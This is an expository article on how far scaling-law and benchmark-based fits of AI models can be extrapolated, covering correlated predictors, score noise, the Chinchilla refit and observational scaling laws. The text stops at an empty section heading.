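# How far scaling and safety fits built on correlated AI evaluation results can be extrapolated

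## Why correlated results make a fit unstable

Forecasts of what future AI models will be able to do, and how safely they will behave, often come from curves fitted to the results of existing models. The data form a table with one row per model. Some columns describe how a developer built the model, such as its size or release date, and others hold its test scores. In most such tables the columns rise together, and models from the same developer have similar rows. A curve can then pass close to every point while its coefficients, and its predictions for a model built in a new way, remain poorly determined.

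A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, has 164 Python programming problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software issues from the code-hosting site GitHub, and an AI agent must fix them so that automated tests pass. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model solves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the model's size (the number of adjustable parameters) and with the amount of training data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

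A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its size, training data or compute. Loss is the model's average error when it predicts the next token of a text, so lower is better. The best-known example, the Chinchilla loss law, predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data. A safety metric is a number meant to measure safe or dangerous behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

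Least squares fits a formula to observed scores by choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's output and the scores. With two predictors, the simplest formula is y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, which describes a plane. The coefficient b₁ is the change in score when x₁ increases by one unit and x₂ stays fixed. The differences left after the fit are called residuals, and every error bar scales with their typical size, σ. A coefficient's standard error is how far its estimate would typically fall from the true value across repeated fits with fresh noise.

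Scaling laws contain exponents, so they are curved, but close to the best fit a curved formula is almost a plane. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) use this fact to analyse scaling laws with the same matrices used for straight-line regression.

### Correlated predictors, correlated benchmarks, related models

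Predictors are collinear when they rise and fall together, so their effects cannot be separated using the data. AI developers with more money train larger models on more text, and budgets have grown from year to year, so size, data, compute and release date increase together. The compute for a standard language model is also roughly proportional to its size multiplied by its data. On a logarithmic scale, compute is therefore nearly the sum of the other two, and no number of results can separate the effects of all three. Kricheli and colleagues also point to scaling studies in which researchers chose to train every model at one fixed ratio of data to size, which makes one predictor an exact multiple of the other.

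A small medical example from Penn State's online statistics course shows the usual effects of correlated predictors. Among 20 patients, weight and body surface area correlate at 0.875. A fit on surface area alone gives a rise in blood pressure of 34.4 mm Hg per square metre. Adding weight to the fit lowers that coefficient to 5.8, with a standard error of 6.1, so the data are compatible with no effect. The standard error of the weight coefficient roughly doubles, from 0.093 in the fit on weight alone to 0.193 in the fit on both. Yet all three fits predict similar blood pressure for a patient who weighs 92 kg and has a surface area of 2 square metres: 112.7 mm Hg from weight alone, 114.1 from surface area alone, and 112.8 from both.

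That reassuring result holds only as long as the predictors keep their old relation to each other. In *Collinearity*, a review for ecologists, Dormann, Elith and colleagues write that predictions within the sampled range are reliable under this condition. Extrapolation is prone to serious error because the relation is likely to change. Suppose the warm places in a data set are also the dry ones, and only rainfall limits plant growth. A fit may attribute part of rainfall's effect to temperature, and it will then wrongly forecast a change in growth for a climate that gets warmer while rainfall stays the same.

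Different benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared pairs of benchmarks on the models they share and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Some of this agreement comes from the choice of models. METR, an evaluation organisation, has measured the length of tasks that models can complete for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only about a year of releases.

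When an analyst uses several correlated benchmarks as predictors, the problem is ordinary collinearity, and a common response is to first combine the benchmarks into a few weighted sums, the principal components. When the benchmarks are the outcomes, one change in training methods could move them all off a shared trend at once, so ten benchmarks that follow the trend are not ten independent confirmations of it. The error bars from ten separate fits do not include this shared risk. Estimating it requires the correlation among the residuals, which may be well below the correlation among the raw scores.

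Finally, models come in model families, which are groups from one developer or base model that share data, architecture or training method. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face and 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% by chance. On HELM the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance. A shared developer raised the agreement on Hugging Face by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6.

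Collinear predictors widen a fit's error bars, which correctly reflects how much the data leave uncertain. Models from the same family instead make the error bars too narrow, because the standard formula counts each model as an independent observation. When one family dominates the sample, the coefficients also reflect that developer's methods, and the fit will probably predict the family's next model better than a model from elsewhere.

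### Noise in a single score

Each individual score is also noisy, and would be even if the models were unrelated. A benchmark has a finite number of questions, and another equally good set would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a percentage score s on n independent questions as √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 84% on HumanEval's 164 problems therefore has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, and a score of 65.5% on 5,000 questions has a standard error of 0.7 points.

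The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from repeated answers. Averaging over repeated answers shrinks only the second part. Miller works out an idealised case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, four answers halve the variance of the score, and repeats can remove at most two thirds of it.

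For AI agents, which take many steps per task, run-to-run variation can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that the gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness in a model's output) to zero did not eliminate the variation. One agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, still had scores ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%.

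Newer models' scores vary between runs by very different amounts. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up software, the standard deviation over three runs ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points across eight agents. In the standard set-up of *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the same partial-credit score in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. An analyst therefore has to measure this noise for each benchmark rather than reuse a figure from another.

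Training adds its own variation. A developer who trained the same model again with another random seed, or with the documents in another order, would get a slightly different score. Because repeated training is too expensive for large models, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in score among the last few checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training, as a substitute.

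Noise of this kind goes into σ. If it is independent from model to model, it averages out as the sample grows. Noise from the choice of questions is partly shared, because the models usually all answer the same questions and an easy set raises all their scores. This shared error mostly moves a fitted curve up or down and changes its slope less. Using the same questions also makes comparisons between models more precise. By Miller's formula for paired scores, if two models' question-by-question scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their averages has half the variance it would have if the models had answered separate sets of questions.

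### Two predictors that correlate at 0.99

Collinearity multiplies noise, and an example with two predictors is enough to calculate by how much. Suppose 30 models have scores on one benchmark, and the predictors are x₁, the logarithm of model size, and x₂, the logarithm of the amount of training data. Both are standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the average model. The two predictors correlate at r = 0.99, and the residual noise is σ = 2 points.

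Least-squares coefficients have variances and covariances given by the matrix σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the table of predictors with an extra column of ones for b₀. Standardising makes that extra column independent of the other two. The variance of b₀ is then σ²/n, and the block for b₁ and b₂ is σ²/n times the inverse of the correlation matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and r elsewhere. The inverse has 1/(1 − r²) on its diagonal and −r/(1 − r²) elsewhere. The predicted mean score at a point (x₁, x₂) is b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and adding up the variances and covariances of its parts gives

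variance = σ²/n × [1 + (x₁² + x₂² − 2r·x₁x₂)/(1 − r²)].

The factor 1/(1 − r²) is the variance inflation factor, the number of times collinearity multiplies the variance of a predictor's coefficient. Its general form is 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from regressing that predictor on all the others. Here it is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50, so collinearity multiplies the standard error of b₁ by about √50, from 2/√30 = 0.37 to 2.59. Getting back to 0.37 by adding models of the same kind would take about 1,500 models instead of 30. The standard error falls only in proportion to σ, so using repeated runs to cut σ from 2 points to 1 would still leave it at 1.29, far above 0.37.

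The condition number describes the fit as a whole. It is the ratio of the correlation matrix's largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the best-determined direction, to its smallest, which corresponds to the worst-determined. For two predictors, the eigenvalues are 1 + r for the direction in which both rise together and 1 − r for the direction in which one rises while the other falls. At r = 0.99, their ratio is 1.99/0.01 = 199. Kricheli and colleagues use this convention, while Dormann and colleagues take the square root, which would give about 14. Dormann and colleagues also remark that usage in the literature is confused, so published condition numbers are comparable only if they use the same definition.

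The table compares the sample with two others that differ only in r.

| | r = 0 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation factor | 1 | 5.3 | 50.3 |
| Condition number | 1 | 19 | 199 |
| Standard error of each coefficient | 0.37 | 0.84 | 2.59 |
| Standard error of the mean prediction at (2, 2) | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Standard error of the mean prediction at (2, 0) | 0.82 | 1.71 | 5.19 |

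At (2, 2), where size and data are both well above average, the collinear sample predicts the mean score to within 0.82 points. That is slightly better than the uncorrelated sample manages, because the collinear models all lie along the line that leads to this point. At (2, 0), a large model with only an average amount of data, the standard error is 5.19. (For the score of one new model, as opposed to the mean of all such models, the residual noise comes on top and the two figures become 2.16 and 5.56.)

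The combination of coordinates in (2, 0) is unusual, although neither coordinate is unusual alone. Among the 30 models, the gap x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a gap of 2 is fourteen standard deviations from the mean. Checking the range of each predictor separately would miss this extrapolation.

A weakly determined direction is a combination of parameter changes that hardly alters the fit to the data but can alter predictions elsewhere. Here, that combination is raising b₁ while lowering b₂. Suppose the best fit has b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 3, and we change these values to 5 and 1. The fitted scores of the 30 models change by about 0.28 points on average, too little to notice under noise of 2 points. The sum of squared residuals rises by 2.4 from an expected minimum of about 108. At (2, 2), both versions predict a score 12 points above the average, but at (2, 0) the original predicts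 6 points above the average and the altered version predicts 10. The standard error is 0.37 for the sum b₁ + b₂ and 5.16 for the difference b₁ − b₂.

Physicists and biologists call models with many such directions "sloppy". In the examples in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007), the eigenvalues span more than a factor of a million, so the region of acceptable parameters is over a thousand times as long as it is wide. The paper uses fitting an ordinary plane as a harmless contrast. A plane fit is unstable only when the data are badly spread, as in the example above. Scaling laws face that risk too, and like other formulas with many interacting parameters, they can also be unstable because of their form.

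A weakly determined direction makes a prediction unreliable only if the prediction depends on it. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), predictions stay well constrained when they depend on the same parameter combinations that the data determine, however uncertain the individual parameters are. A fit to collinear data can therefore predict well while the predictors stay correlated in the same way, but poorly once that correlation breaks. Even while the correlation holds, the prediction assumes that the formula is right. The 0.82 at (2, 2) does not account for the error that would come from fitting a plane to a curved relationship.

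Dormann and colleagues fitted a range of regression and machine-learning methods to simulated data with strong collinearity, then tested the fitted models on data with a different pattern of collinearity. Every method predicted worse on the new data, including those designed for collinear data.

### The effective number of models

The calculation so far treated the 30 models as independent. If they come in families whose members have correlated results, they carry less information than 30 independent models would. The effective number of models is the number of independent models that would carry the same information. Suppose we average over n models in families of m, where two members of the same family correlate at ρ and members of different families are uncorrelated. Each model shares part of its deviation with its m − 1 siblings, so the variance of the average is σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].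 The effective number is therefore n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

One hundred models in ten families of ten, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.6, are equivalent to 100/6.4, or about 16, independent models. The true error bar on their average is 2.5 times as wide as one that assumes all hundred are independent. Adding more models from the same families barely helps. With twenty models per family the effective number is still about 16, and it cannot exceed 10/0.6, or about 17, however many are added. Adding one model from each of ten unrelated developers to the original hundred would raise it to almost 19.

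Miller applies the same reasoning to questions. In DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, so the questions provided only as much information as roughly a ninth as many independent questions. If scores within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation.

The hundred models may be equivalent to fewer than 16 independent ones. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, even when they have different developers and architectures. Their measure is agreement on single questions, which can't be used as ρ in the formula, but it suggests that separate families are related. A correlation of just 0.1 between members of different families would reduce the equivalent number of independent models from about 16 to 6.5.

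The count also depends on what the analyst is estimating. For the slope on a single predictor, the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ becomes 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρ, where ρₓ is the predictor's correlation within families. If all members of a family share one value, such as a release date, then ρₓ is 1 and the hundred models again count as about 16. If every family covers the same spread of sizes, ρₓ is −1/9 and the factor falls to 0.4. The hundred models then give a more precise slope on size than a hundred unrelated models would, provided that all ten families follow the same slope, because comparing models within a family cancels whatever they have in common.

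## The Chinchilla loss law and its refits

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied this trade-off in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and summarised the results in one formula:

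L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

Here L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the value L approaches as N and D grow without limit. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A·N^(−α) is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets the scale of this term, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. If α is 0.35, doubling N removes about a fifth of the term. B and β do the same for the extra loss from limited data. The law is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained according to its own results.

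Training compute C is roughly 6·N·D, so at a fixed budget a 1% larger model gets about 1% less data. That change shrinks the size term by about α per cent and increases the data term by about β per cent. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, at α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β). The best model size therefore grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β), and the best amount of data as C^(1−a). If the exponents are equal, a is 0.5 and size and data should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded. They trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter.

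### Fitting the five parameters

The team estimated the best trade-off in several ways. One of them, now called Approach 3 and used in many later scaling laws, fits the formula directly to all runs. Each residual z is the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss, so it is roughly a relative error. The fit minimizes the Huber loss, which equals z²/2 when |z| is at most δ and δ(|z| − δ/2) when |z| is larger. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, so the penalty grows linearly rather than quadratically once the error exceeds about 0.1%, which limits the influence of a few failed runs.

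Because no formula directly gives the coefficients with the lowest total penalty, the team searched for them with L-BFGS, a local optimiser that starts from a guess and adjusts it until further steps barely reduce the penalty. The penalty has several local minima, so the result can depend on the starting guess. The team therefore ran the optimiser from 4,500 starting points, covering every combination of five values each for α, β and log E and six values each for log A and log B, and kept the result with the lowest penalty.

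### An optimiser that stopped too early

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 245 training runs from a published scatter plot, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. They excluded five runs that had unusually high losses and very little training data for the model's size, and fitted the formula to the other 240.

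| | Original estimate | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The original coefficients fitted the rebuilt data badly, partly because they were rounded. The paper printed β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this rounding makes the data term 13% too large, which adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Besiroglu and colleagues measured each fit by its log likelihood, where higher is better. It was 562 for the rounded coefficients, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit, so rounding explains most of the gap between the original fit and the refit.

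The remaining gap arose because the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of summing them. The average is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so improvements soon fell below the optimiser's stopping threshold. One of the original lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the replication appeared.

Because of the mistake, the original coefficients imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. This contradicts both the 20 used for Chinchilla and the results of the Chinchilla team's other methods. The refit gives about 20. The balance condition above explains the difference. At Chinchilla's size and data, α times the size term and β times the data term are both 0.028 in the refit, so neither a larger model nor more data would be a better use of the compute.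 With the original coefficients, the products are 0.029 and 0.041, which favours more data.

### The bootstrap and its failure

Early stopping also made the error bars unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for *a*, which they estimated with the bootstrap, a method that measures uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data. In the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, putting each run back after drawing it, so some runs appeared several times in a sample and on average about 37% did not appear at all. They refitted the formula to each of 4,000 such samples. The standard deviation of the 4,000 estimates of a coefficient is its standard error.

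The bootstrap works only if every refit reaches its minimum. In the original analysis, the optimiser stopped early in the bootstrap refits too, so the estimates agreed with each other because they all stayed close to their starting values and depended little on the data. The replication found a standard error of 0.018 for a, which makes the 80% confidence interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would need about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000 in total. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

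Even a working bootstrap treats the runs as independent and the formula as correct. It measures how much the coefficients depend on which runs were sampled, but not the error that arises if the formula stops holding at larger scales.

The standard errors also show that the fit only weakly constrains some joint changes in B and β. The standard error is 62% of the estimate for B but only about 5% for β. At 20 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 and B by 61% leaves the data term unchanged. Most of the uncertainty about B therefore comes from the uncertainty about β, and the data term is much better determined than either coefficient.

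E, the loss floor, is part of the same trade-off, because a lower floor with a slower decline can look almost the same over a limited range as a higher floor with a faster decline. The original coefficients and the refit differ in this way, as their predicted losses show.

| Model size and data | Original (unrounded) | Refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.531 | 2.530 | less than 0.001 |
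| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |
| No limit on either | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

For a model in the middle of the data, the original fit and the refit predict almost the same loss. At Chinchilla's scale, their predictions differ by 0.053. Because the loss curve is nearly flat close to its floor, small errors in loss become large errors in compute. If the refit is right, a developer would need about ten times Chinchilla's compute to reach the loss that the original coefficients predict for Chinchilla.

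### Errors in the parameter counts

The published parameter counts may also have been a source of error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) applied a standard counting formula to the published architectures and got a different number from the reported one for all 50 models in the original table. The difference was 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. A variant of the formula that counts more parameters in the attention layers, which relate tokens to each other, reproduces 44 of the 50 reported counts.

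They ran the fit with all three sets of counts. None of the five coefficients changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways:

- Multiplying every count by the same constant changes A and leaves the exponents almost unchanged. The best ratio moves up or down but still does not depend on the compute budget.
- Adding a constant to every count changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. With constants between about −40 million and +40 million, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. The best ratio then rises or falls with compute.
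- Stretching or compressing the spread of model sizes changes α in inverse proportion and also gives the ratio a trend.
- Adding random noise mainly widens the error bars, and it raises the estimated ratio.

An additive error is realistic because some studies count the embedding parameters (the table that turns each token into numbers) and others do not. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Pearce and Song (2024) in which counting these parameters raised α from 0.135 to 0.366. But the largest additive errors Schaeffer and colleagues tried are extreme for this dataset, since they are about as big as the smallest Chinchilla model.

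Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice, and the evidence supports this for the ratio of data to model size. Predictions of the loss at much larger scales are less reliable, because the additive errors moved E by 0.33, more than twice the difference between the original fit and the refit.

### The parabola method

Approach 2, another of the original methods, avoids fitting the full formula. Researchers choose several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one. For each budget, they plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size. They then plot best size against compute budget on logarithmic axes and fit a line, whose slope is the exponent a.

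Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this method is systematically biased, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026). The true curve is not a parabola, even if the Chinchilla formula holds exactly and there is no noise. The bias appears when the tested sizes span a wide range or are not centred on the best size, and when α and β differ.

The bias comes from unequal exponents in the loss formula. At a fixed budget, the loss is E + P·e^(−αx) + Q·e^(βx), where x is the logarithm of model size relative to the best size, and P and Q are the size and data terms at the optimum. If α = β, the curve is symmetric, and a parabola fitted to sizes placed evenly around the optimum has its minimum at the optimum. If the exponents differ, one side of the curve is steeper, which shifts the parabola's minimum away from the optimum.

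As the budget grows, P and Q shrink by the same factor and the curve keeps its shape. If the tested sizes keep the same position relative to the optimum, the estimated best size is therefore wrong by a constant factor, but the exponent a is still correct. If that position drifts from one budget to the next, a is wrong too, and the error in the estimated best size grows as the fit is extrapolated further. More runs on the same grid would not remove this error.

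### The range of near-optimal fits

Besiroglu and colleagues showed that a poor optimiser can return the wrong curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei ask how much the forecast can vary even when the optimiser works well. They study near-optimal fits, which are all the parameter settings whose fitting error is close to the minimum. Statisticians call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect.

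Mlodozeniec and Frei map this set with branch and bound, a search that divides the space of possible parameters into boxes and discards a box only after proving that it contains nothing useful. A local optimiser cannot map the set because it returns one parameter setting, without showing whether a better one exists elsewhere or whether very different settings fit equally well.

The proof rewrites the law for one predictor x, such as compute, from L = E + A·x^(−α) to L = E + C·r^s. Here x_min is the smallest x in the data, s = ln(x/x_min), C is the value of A·x^(−α) at x_min, and r = e^(−α). Since s is never negative in the data, raising E, C or r never lowers a prediction. The lowest prediction in a box of parameter values is therefore at the corner where all three are smallest, and the highest is at the corner where all three are largest.

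If a box has E between 1.8 and 1.9, C between 0.5 and 0.6, and r between 0.70 and 0.75, the lowest possible prediction for a run with s = 2 is 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.70² = 2.045, and the highest is 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.75² = 2.238. If the measured loss was 2.30, every fit in the box is at least 2.7% too low on that run. Averaging the penalties for the smallest possible error on each run gives a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box.

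The search proceeds as follows:

1. Start with one box that covers all the parameter values under consideration, and test a few points in it.
2. Take the box with the smallest lower bound and cut it in half along its widest side.
3. Compute a lower bound for each half and test new points in it. Discard a half if its bound is no better than the best fit found so far.
4. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the smallest remaining lower bound.

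At that point no fit in the starting box can be better by more than the tolerance. A second search finds the guaranteed prediction range at a larger scale, which contains the loss predicted by every near-optimal fit in the starting box. It examines the boxes with the highest possible predictions first, discards those that cannot contain a near-optimal fit, and splits the rest. It stops when the box with the highest remaining prediction contains only near-optimal fits, up to a small extra tolerance. That box's highest prediction is the upper end of the range. A similar search that starts with the lowest possible predictions gives the lower end.

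Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted a three-parameter law to synthetic data. Two fits, both within 1% of the lowest possible fitting error, gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the training range. Each end of the guaranteed range took less than a minute to compute.

A 1% difference in fitting error is too small to choose between such curves. In ordinary least squares with 100 independent runs, it corresponds to an increase of about one noise variance in the sum of squared residuals, while the usual 95% confidence interval for a single coefficient allows an increase of 3.84 noise variances. The comparison gives the right order of magnitude for the Huber loss, although that loss is not a sum of squares.

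### Four published datasets

Guaranteed ranges for the full five-parameter law required too much computation at such small tolerances, so Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search on four published datasets: the rebuilt Chinchilla runs, runs from Meta's Llama 3, 149 runs on an open text collection called DCLM, and Delphi, a set of models discussed below. On each dataset, they fitted the law by Approach 3 from 3,125 starting points, close to the standard number, then searched for the most extreme forecasts among all fits at least as good as the result. At 300 times the largest training compute, these forecasts of the compute needed for a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A local search can miss more extreme fits, so the true spread may be wider.

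Part of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation. If the standard procedure stops well above the minimum, fits that a better optimiser would have beaten still count as "at least as good". The first branch-and-bound search, which is still computationally feasible for five parameters, showed that the standard fits had fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 data a grid of 32 points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

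Mlodozeniec and Frei give no exact split between the two causes, and the split must differ between datasets. Where the standard fit's error is only 2% above the minimum, all the competing fits are nearly optimal, and almost all of the spread comes from ambiguity in the data. Where it is 180% above, the competing fits can have up to 2.8 times the minimum error, and a better optimiser would rule many of them out. The synthetic example shows that ambiguity alone can produce a spread of this size, but the figure of 146 does not measure the uncertainty that would remain after a perfect fit.

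The analysis also takes the measured losses as given, although most runs have a single random seed and another seed would shift the whole set of near-optimal fits. A bootstrap covers some of that variation but normally keeps only one fit per sample, so the two methods measure different parts of the uncertainty.

### Long extrapolations depend on E

Training many small models provides more data and takes little compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the fits on models with up to 268 million. The fits worked over this range, but only after they thoroughly tuned the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. No law was visible with 4 or 16 hyperparameter configurations per scale. The law was imprecise with 64 and accurate with 256.

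Poor tuning is worse than ordinary noise because it affects small models most, which makes the curve look too steep. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A light search therefore tends to leave small models further above their best loss than large ones, and repeating it would not correct the bias.

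Even with good tuning, sampling variation limited how far the law could be extrapolated. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to several independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because each levelled off at its own estimate of E and those estimates varied widely. Small models' losses are far above E, so they provide little information about its value. Comparing two designs by extrapolating to a very large scale therefore amounts to comparing two poor estimates of E.

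Their own case study had this problem. It compared two versions of the transformer, the standard language-model architecture. One version normalises, or rescales, the numbers inside the network before each main layer, and the other does so after. Normalising first was better at every scale near the data. When each version was fitted with its own E, the curves crossed and normalising afterwards looked better beyond the tested sizes, but when both shared one E, normalising first stayed ahead. Both sets of curves predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the long-range ranking depended on whether the versions shared one E, which the experiment could not test.

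### Delphi's forecast at 300 times the compute

The best evidence for long extrapolation comes from Delphi, a set of language models by Will Held and the Marin community, an open research project. *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026) reports the work. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team used its smaller models to forecast the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and about 600 billion training tokens, and recorded the forecast in advance. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 0.2% error in loss at Chinchilla's scale corresponds to a difference of only about 15% in compute, so the forecast was also accurate by that stricter measure.

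Delphi held nearly everything fixed except scale. All models used the same basic architecture, taken from the Qwen 3 family, and the same tokenizer, mixture of public datasets, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. A fixed rule lowered the learning rate for longer training runs, so the team did not tune each large model separately.

However, the ratio of training tokens to parameters varied across the suite. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* has about one token per parameter, while the largest Delphi model has 25. The suite thus avoids the collinearity between size and data that arises when every run uses the same ratio.

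Forecast accuracy still depended on the choice of fit. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for seven large Delphi runs, fitting the new ones to 81 smaller runs. The Delphi team's own forecast had an average error of 0.018 in the loss. A Chinchilla law fitted to the smaller runs had an error of 0.149, about eight times as large. The best method combined that law with a machine-learning model that predicted its residuals, for an average error of 0.009.

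That combined method also shows that a test within the range of the data can understate a forecast's error. When *Meta Models* left out one compute budget at a time among the smaller runs, the average error was 0.004, but at the largest scale it was 0.032.

Delphi's accurate forecast is consistent with the wide ranges that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, even though Delphi's data are among their four examples. Their range contains every five-parameter curve that fits the runs at least as well as the standard result, and an accurate forecast shows only that one curve was close to the truth. Delphi's seven test runs also cover only three compute budgets. Six are repeats with different seeds at two of the budgets, and only the seventh is at about 300 times the fitted compute.

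A success outside language modelling makes luck a less likely explanation. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models of particle-physics data. The researchers fitted it to 136 combinations of compute and model size, after trying several learning rates and seeds for each. The law predicted five later models, trained with up to 113 times the largest compute used in the fit, with a mean error of 0.26% and a maximum of 0.66%.

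Both projects extrapolated in scale and kept the training recipe fixed. A new recipe can change all five parameters of the law, and more runs with the old recipe could not be used to estimate by how much. In the experiments by Lourie and colleagues, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error of the extrapolations by 98%.

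## Scaling laws built from public models

Delphi's forecast relied on dozens of training runs with one recipe. Most researchers cannot pay for such runs, but developers have released hundreds of models that anyone can test. A model family usually has only three to five sizes, and scores rise with compute along a different curve in each family, so a single scaling law typically does not fit all families, as *Sloth* (2024) notes. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) pooled about 100 public models by replacing compute with a measure of capability calculated from the models' benchmark scores.

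### From benchmark scores to a forecast

The main fit uses 77 base models, which have learned only to predict text, from 21 families. The method has four steps:

1. Collect each model's scores B₁ to B₈ on eight benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages.
2. Subtract each benchmark's mean and calculate the principal components, S_k = γ_k1·B₁ + … + γ_k8·B₈. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most between models, when the squared weights must add up to 1. Each later component varies most among the sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones and have weights perpendicular to theirs. Keep the first three.
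3. Within each family f, relate the components to training compute C by a straight line, S = θ_f·log C + ν_f.
4. Fit the accuracy Y on a new task with an S-shaped curve, Y = (1 − h) + h·sigmoid(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and h, which is usually 1, allows for a floor above zero.

The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance in the scores, and the first three captured about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within families that kept their training methods constant, the first component rose linearly with log compute, with R² above 0.9. However, a line through two points always fits perfectly, and only 14 of the 21 families have three or more members.

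A forecast for a new task needs only step 4, which takes the new model's own benchmark scores as input. The method therefore also works for models like GPT-4, whose developer has not disclosed the training compute. However, forecasting a model that nobody has trained yet also requires step 3, and θ_f and ν_f can be estimated only for families that already have several members.

### What the components keep and discard

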